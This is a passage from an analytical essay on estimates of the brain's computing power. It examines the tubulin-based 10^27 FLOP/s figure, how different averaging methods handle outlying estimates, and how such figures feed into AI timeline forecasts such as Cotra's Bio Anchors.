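The reply therefore protects Orch OR from the evidence of working AI systems, but it can't also support 10^27 FLOP/s as the speed a machine needs. If consciousness lies beyond computation, a computer's speed is irrelevant to whether it is conscious. According to Orch OR, an ordinary computer that simulated every switch of every tubulin would still not be conscious, because it would calculate the collapses without undergoing them. The claim that machines need 10^27 FLOP/s to match human performance is a separate one, which researchers can test against working AI systems.

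## How much weight a forecast should give the high figure

A forecaster who thinks the tubulin count is probably, but not certainly, wrong has to give it some weight. However, 10^27 is so much larger than the other estimates that it can dominate a weighted average even if it has only a one in a thousand chance of being right.

### How one entry stretches the published range

Published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's activities run from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to a summary by AI Impacts (2015, last updated in 2019). Both ends of that range come from an appendix table in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation. AI Impacts reprints the table but warns that it has not reviewed the estimates and that some of them do not look credible even at first glance.

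The 10^28 figure is Tuszynski's microtubule estimate. The next highest figure, 10^23, is Thagard's count of proteins, and every other entry is about 2 × 10^18 or lower. Tuszynski's estimate alone accounts for the top five of the range's sixteen orders of magnitude, and the two protein-based estimates together account for almost ten.

The range on the AI Impacts page, 10^13 to 10^28 FLOP/s, records only the lowest and highest published estimates, so readers can easily misjudge what lies between them. One amateur estimate of the brain's capacity, posted online, cites the page and calls this range "the academic consensus", although the range doesn't show what most researchers accept. The writer is reassured that his own result, between 10^18 and 10^20, agrees with it, but almost any estimate would fall inside a range that wide.

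The middle of the range is just as misleading. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 10^12 and 10^28 is 10^20, which is 100,000 times Carlsmith's median of 10^15 and higher than eleven of the thirteen processing speeds in Sandberg and Bostrom's table. The median of those thirteen speeds is 2 × 10^16, if we ignore differences in units and use the middle of any entry given as a range. Removing Tuszynski's estimate lowers that median by less than a third.

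Several of the other entries contain mistakes:

- One entry assumes at least 50 billion neurons, each with 20,000 synapses and firing 40 times a second. That makes at least 4 × 10^16 synaptic operations per second, but the table gives 2 × 10^12, which is what you get by leaving out the synapses.
- Another allows 1,200 FLOP/s for each compartment of a Hodgkin-Huxley model. A compartment needs about that many FLOPs per millisecond, so the total should be roughly 10^21 and not 10^18.
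- In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Thagard multiplies a billion by 100 billion and gets 10^17, although the answer is 10^20. Carlsmith then lists Thagard's final estimate as 10^21, a hundred times lower than the table does.

Correcting the first two mistakes raises the median only to about 3 × 10^16. The median is a much safer summary of the list than the highest and lowest figures, which depend on the most unusual entries.

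### Averaging 10^15 and 10^27

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that a machine needs 10^15 FLOP/s to match the brain and a 2 per cent chance that it needs 10^27. There are three common ways to reduce this to one number:

arithmetic mean = 0.98 × 10^15 + 0.02 × 10^27 = 2 × 10^25

geometric mean = 10^(0.98 × 15 + 0.02 × 27) = 10^15.24 = about 2 × 10^15

median = 10^15

The arithmetic mean averages the figures themselves, while the geometric mean averages their exponents. The median is the value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, which here is the more probable of the two figures. The same beliefs therefore give answers that differ by ten orders of magnitude, depending on which method is used. The table shows how each answer changes with the probability given to 10^27.

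| Chance that 10^27 is right | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 2 × 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 0.1% | 10^24 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 2% | 2 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 10% | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 10^15 |
| 40% | 4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^19 | 10^15 |
| 60% | 6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 10^27 |

The high figure dominates the arithmetic mean unless its chance of being right is below about one in a trillion, and nobody can judge probabilities that finely. The mean also depends heavily on which extreme figures the forecaster includes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating every molecule in the brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s. Giving that figure a one in a billion chance would raise the mean to 10^34, whatever chance the forecast gave 10^27.

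The median has the opposite weakness. The high figure doesn't affect it until the chance that the figure is right exceeds one half, and then the median jumps twelve orders of magnitude.

None of these averages is correct for every purpose, so the choice depends on how the number will be used. The arithmetic mean suits someone who must buy all the computing power required, whatever the cost. At the 2020 price of a V100, 10^15 FLOP/s would cost $100,000, and 10^27 would cost $10^17, roughly a thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. The expected cost is about $2 × 10^15, which no buyer could pay. A buyer who gives up after spending $1 billion faces an expected cost of at most about $20 million and a 2 per cent chance of failure, whether the high figure is 10^27 or 10^28.

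For predicting dates, the geometric mean is more useful, because under steady growth the waiting time depends on the number of doublings. Reaching 10^27 takes forty more doublings than reaching 10^15. A 2 per cent chance of needing them adds 0.8 of a doubling on average, or less than a year if computing power doubles annually. The median date doesn't change. The forecaster believes there will probably be no delay, with a small chance of a very long one, and so should not describe this as a delay of a few months.

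Some questions involve dividing the available computing power by the requirement for each machine. A data centre with 10^21 FLOP/s could run a million machines that need 10^15 FLOP/s each, but none that need 10^27. If the lower requirement has a 98 per cent probability and the higher one 2 per cent, the expected number of machines is 980,000, which is 2 per cent less than if the higher figure were ignored.

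The exact probability matters most to someone who wants to be nearly certain of having enough computing power. With a 2 per cent chance of 10^27, a planner who wants 95 per cent confidence needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but 99 per cent confidence requires 10^27. If the chance were half a per cent, 10^15 would be enough for either. The planner therefore needs a way to choose between 2 per cent and half a per cent, and people who study the brain disagree about where to start.

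### Assuming the most demanding case

Stephen Larson co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, he argues that anyone who leaves a biological detail out of a model should have to show that it doesn't matter. Until they do, he would default to the most demanding estimates and allow for all the information processing in a cell.

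Larson's work on the worm gives him good reasons for this. A very simple network can make a simulated worm crawl forwards, but it needs retraining to make the worm crawl backwards. Even then, nobody knows whether the simulated worm reverses as often as a real one, or for the same reasons. Larson also tried and failed to show that models could ignore temperature and acidity.

Larson suspects a streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. Neuroscientists may regard spikes as the brain's main way of processing information partly because spikes are easy to measure. Carlsmith shares the concern and cites an example from Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Researchers have the concept of a postsynaptic potential, the small change in a cell's voltage when a signal arrives, because an electrode technique can detect it. They pay much less attention to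 how ion channels change with experience, which current techniques measure very badly.

Biologists have made surprising discoveries of this kind before. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas September 17 2019*, Jonas lists several that changed his view of what living systems might compute, including RNA that doesn't code for proteins and the complexity of the cell's three-dimensional structure. He disagrees with people who suggest that the basic units are simple and that biology looks complicated only because it has to be robust.

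This is a good reason to allow for figures above the synapse count, but it doesn't favour 10^27. The missing complexity could be in dendrites, ion channels or the control of genes as easily as in microtubules, and modelling it might take ten times as much computation or a million times as much. Complicated biology doesn't always require a large model. The estimate based on a layer 5 pyramidal cell fell a thousandfold in three years because researchers found a better way to imitate the same cell.

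The most demanding case is also unclear. A forecaster who plans for 10^27 operations per second because nobody has ruled it out has no obvious reason not to plan for the 10^43 that a molecular simulation would need. Which assumption is cautious also depends on the decision. Someone buying a computer to emulate a brain should worry that the requirement is higher than expected, while a government preparing for powerful AI should worry that it is lower, because machines could then match people sooner.

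Larson thinks the evidence is too weak to support any conclusion about FLOP/s. He doesn't claim that the requirement is high, and he considers it possible that the worm's neurons do fairly little computation that matters for its behaviour. A forecaster has to give some answer even when a scientist can leave the question open. Carlsmith also distinguishes between how people should do neuroscience and how they should bet now on what it will find. He adds that if we begin with a strong belief in the brain's complexity and demand proof to the contrary, we are unlikely ever to get it.

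### Starting with the simplest model

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, Meister says that he starts with the simplest explanation and adds to it only when the evidence forces him to. He says that some of his colleagues instead think of the most complicated way something could work and then assume that nature does it that way.

His main evidence is the retina, which he doesn't consider especially simple tissue. It probably has about a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter, yet networks of point neurons predict its output well. Its chemistry can also be simpler to model than it looks. The retina adjusts to changes in lighting through a series of chemical reactions, mostly in its light-sensitive cells, but a model with only three variables gets the adjustment about 80 per cent right.

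When simple models do fail, Meister expects a small addition to be enough. For example, the tuft of dendrites at the top of a cortical pyramidal cell behaves differently from the cell body, and two point neurons joined together capture this fairly well while roughly doubling the computation. By this standard, many slightly better models would have to fail before a trillionfold increase was justified.

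Larson replies that simple models look good partly because people judge them by the cases where they have worked. He doesn't accept the retina as a guide to the rest of the brain, where the cells, circuits and functions are different. Meister himself explains that the retina is easier to study because researchers control the light that enters it and know that its job is to send visual signals to the brain. In the hippocampus, deep inside the brain, they can record spikes but can't tell which features of the spikes matter. It is therefore hard to show that a model of the hippocampus is wrong, because nobody knows exactly what it should reproduce.

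Meister's approach therefore works better for choosing a best guess than for deciding how confident to be in it. If the available tools can't detect a process, the lack of evidence for it is a poor reason to put its probability close to zero.

### Spreading probability across several hypotheses

A forecaster can avoid choosing a default by giving each hypothesis some probability. Carlsmith does this for the brain's computing power, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in a much larger forecast. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about her 2020 report, Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 per cent chance by 2100. "Transformative" means having an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

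*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, explains how the forecast worked. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. She did not know which comparison with biology was right, so she used several, called anchors, and gave each a weight. Some assumed a system that computes about as much as a human brain. These differed in whether the system had to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years, because longer tasks take more computation to learn. Another anchor used the total computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history.

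She then estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow. Effective compute is the computation that AI companies can afford for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms that let the same hardware achieve more. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the requirement.

With this method, a forecaster can give a doubtful hypothesis a small weight instead of treating it as certainly false or averaging it with the others in a way that makes it dominate. For example, an extra anchor based on the tubulin-derived figure of 10^27, with a weight of 2 per cent, would take at most two percentage points off the chance of transformative AI by any given date.

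Cotra's median of 2052 now looks too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Relying mainly on one paper about image recognition, Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30 per cent a year, whereas later data put the improvement at about 200 per cent. The weights on the anchors mattered less. According to the retrospective, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the anchor for a human-sized brain that learns tasks lasting hours to days would barely change the result.

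Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. After five years at those rates, effective compute would be more than 200 times higher than expected. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. When John Crox later put the measured growth rates into that version, the predicted date moved to 2030.

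The growth rate also affects how many years the tubulin hypothesis would add to a forecast. Twelve more orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, but only about 12 years at 10.7 times, if growth could continue that long. Much of the faster rate comes from companies spending more each year, which they can't do indefinitely.

A forecast that spreads probability over the requirement but treats everything else as known is therefore less thorough than it looks. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those the retrospective now gives as typical. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. A few more weeks on it would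 probably have improved her forecast more than research on microtubules.

### Rejecting forecasts based on the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can use the brain's computing power to calculate when human-level AI will arrive. He accepts that it will arrive eventually, because the brain is proof that the problem has a solution. He makes his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), partly through imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters. The first is with Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* projected human-level AI for about 2010.

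He argues that the computation a machine needs depends on how it works, and that researchers may not have invented the method yet. A new method could reduce the requirement by a large and unpredictable amount. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this with aviation. People could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could by 1920, and a smooth estimate of "algorithmic progress" would not have captured that change.

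If Yudkowsky is right, whether the brain performs 10^15 or 10^27 operations per second doesn't matter for predicting AI, because we can't infer from either number when engineers will find a working method or how much computation it will use.

A defender of the biological approach can reply that the brain still gives a rough upper limit on the computation a machine will need to match it, since engineers who find better methods will need less. The high figure is much less useful as a limit, because a machine that needs no more than 10^27 FLOP/s could arrive at any time from now until many decades from now.

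The record since 2021 is mixed. According to the retrospective, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, and AI has improved fairly steadily as companies have used more computation. Correcting a single input would have brought Cotra's forecast close to current ones. But Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050 and once, not entirely seriously, offered even odds on 2030. That now looks better than Cotra's median, although progress has come through existing methods instead of new ones. Human-level AI has not yet arrived, and one forecast is too little evidence to show whether Cotra's method was sound or she was lucky in her choice of anchors.

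### What forecasters use now

Many forecasters no longer start from estimates of the brain's computing power. The forecasting group AI Futures looks at the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The group guesses that AI will begin to improve itself in earnest once it can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. The group also considers how much AI speeds up programmers and how fast AI companies' revenue is growing.

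This kind of forecast doesn't require knowing how often tubulins switch. A forecaster who believes the tubulin count might expect AI progress to stall, but a stall would show up first in task lengths. Unless that happens, the count gives no reason to change the forecast date.

Brain-based figures are still used for other purposes. Davidson's model takes its training requirement from Cotra's anchors, so even the recalculated date of 2030 depends on them indirectly. Two papers from 2026, Sharma's and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, also rely on a figure for the brain, and changing it changes their results by the same factor. Replacing 10^15 with 10^27 would reduce an estimate of a trillion digital minds to one.

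### A procedure for weighing the figures

The disagreements above suggest a way to handle any estimate of the brain's computing power:

1. State what one unit is, and whether the total counts physical events, operations that the brain uses or the FLOP/s that a machine needs.
2. Grade each input separately, according to whether researchers have measured it, inferred it or assumed it.
3. Check the total against physical limits.
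4. Treat estimates that share a method as one piece of evidence.
5. Report a high figure that depends on assumed inputs as a separate scenario, with its own probability.

The table applies the first four steps to the two counts.

| | Synapse count | Tubulin count |
|---|---|---|
| What the total counts | FLOP/s that a machine needs | Proposed physical events |
| Number of parts | Measured, to within about a factor of ten | Inferred, with versions that differ a hundredfold |
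| Events per second | Measured in some cells and inferred from energy use | Assumed from theory |
| Computation per event | Judgement, from 1 to 100 FLOPs | Assumed to be one operation |
| Energy limit | Far below it | Far above it unless nearly every step is reversible |
| Support from other methods | Some, from the retina and from energy use | None |

The last input to the synapse count is a judgement that could be wrong by more than the stated range. But that is the count's only weak input, and several groups of researchers have tested models that bear on it. The tubulin count has two assumed inputs, and its total is not in the unit a forecaster needs.

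Carlsmith points out that the synapse estimates are "strongly correlated", so if the basic approach is wrong, all of them are wrong. Seven of the thirteen processing speeds in Sandberg and Bostrom's table are synapse counts of some kind, so they shouldn't count as seven independent estimates. Grouping the estimates by method prevents this double counting, but giving every method equal weight creates a different problem. The table contains about six methods: synapse counts, the retina, the energy of nerve impulses, detailed models of neurons, proteins and microtubules. Averaging the exponents with equal weight for each method gives about 10^19, which is higher than eleven of the thirteen entries. Microtubules would get a sixth of the total weight just for being a different method. The weight of each group should depend on the evidence for its inputs.

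The fifth step is to estimate the probability of the high scenario. One way is to break the scenario into claims that must all be true. A machine would need 10^27 operations per second only if all four claims behind the tubulin count hold, from tubulin having distinct states to neurons using the information, and if a fifth claim also holds, that a machine must reproduce each switch to perform as well as the brain. If each claim had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. At 30 per cent each, it would be about a quarter of one per cent.

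This method can mislead, because people tend to underestimate a scenario's probability when they divide it into many steps, and a different mechanism might produce an equally high figure. Still, it shows that someone who chooses 2 per cent has to be fairly optimistic about claims with little or no direct evidence, and is not just making a cautious allowance for the unknown. The scenario's probability also has to fit within the less than 10 per cent that Carlsmith gives to all possibilities above 10^21 FLOP/s combined.

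The forecaster should also separate the idea that microtubules compute from the figure of 10^27. Tubulins could do useful computation much more slowly than Hameroff assumed, at rates the brain's energy supply would allow. Anyone who gives microtubule computing a 2 per cent chance should therefore assign a good part of that probability to totals far below 10^27.

A forecaster could give a best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s, with a likely range of 10^13 to 10^17, and add a separate sentence about microtubules. That sentence might give a 1 per cent chance that microtubules do computing that a machine would have to copy, and a tenth of that chance that this requires anything like 10^27 FLOP/s. Readers who disagree with the 1 per cent can replace it without redoing the main estimate, which they couldn't do if the forecaster had averaged it into a single figure. The forecaster can also revise it, for example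 if neurons turn out to work normally with tubulins that cannot switch.
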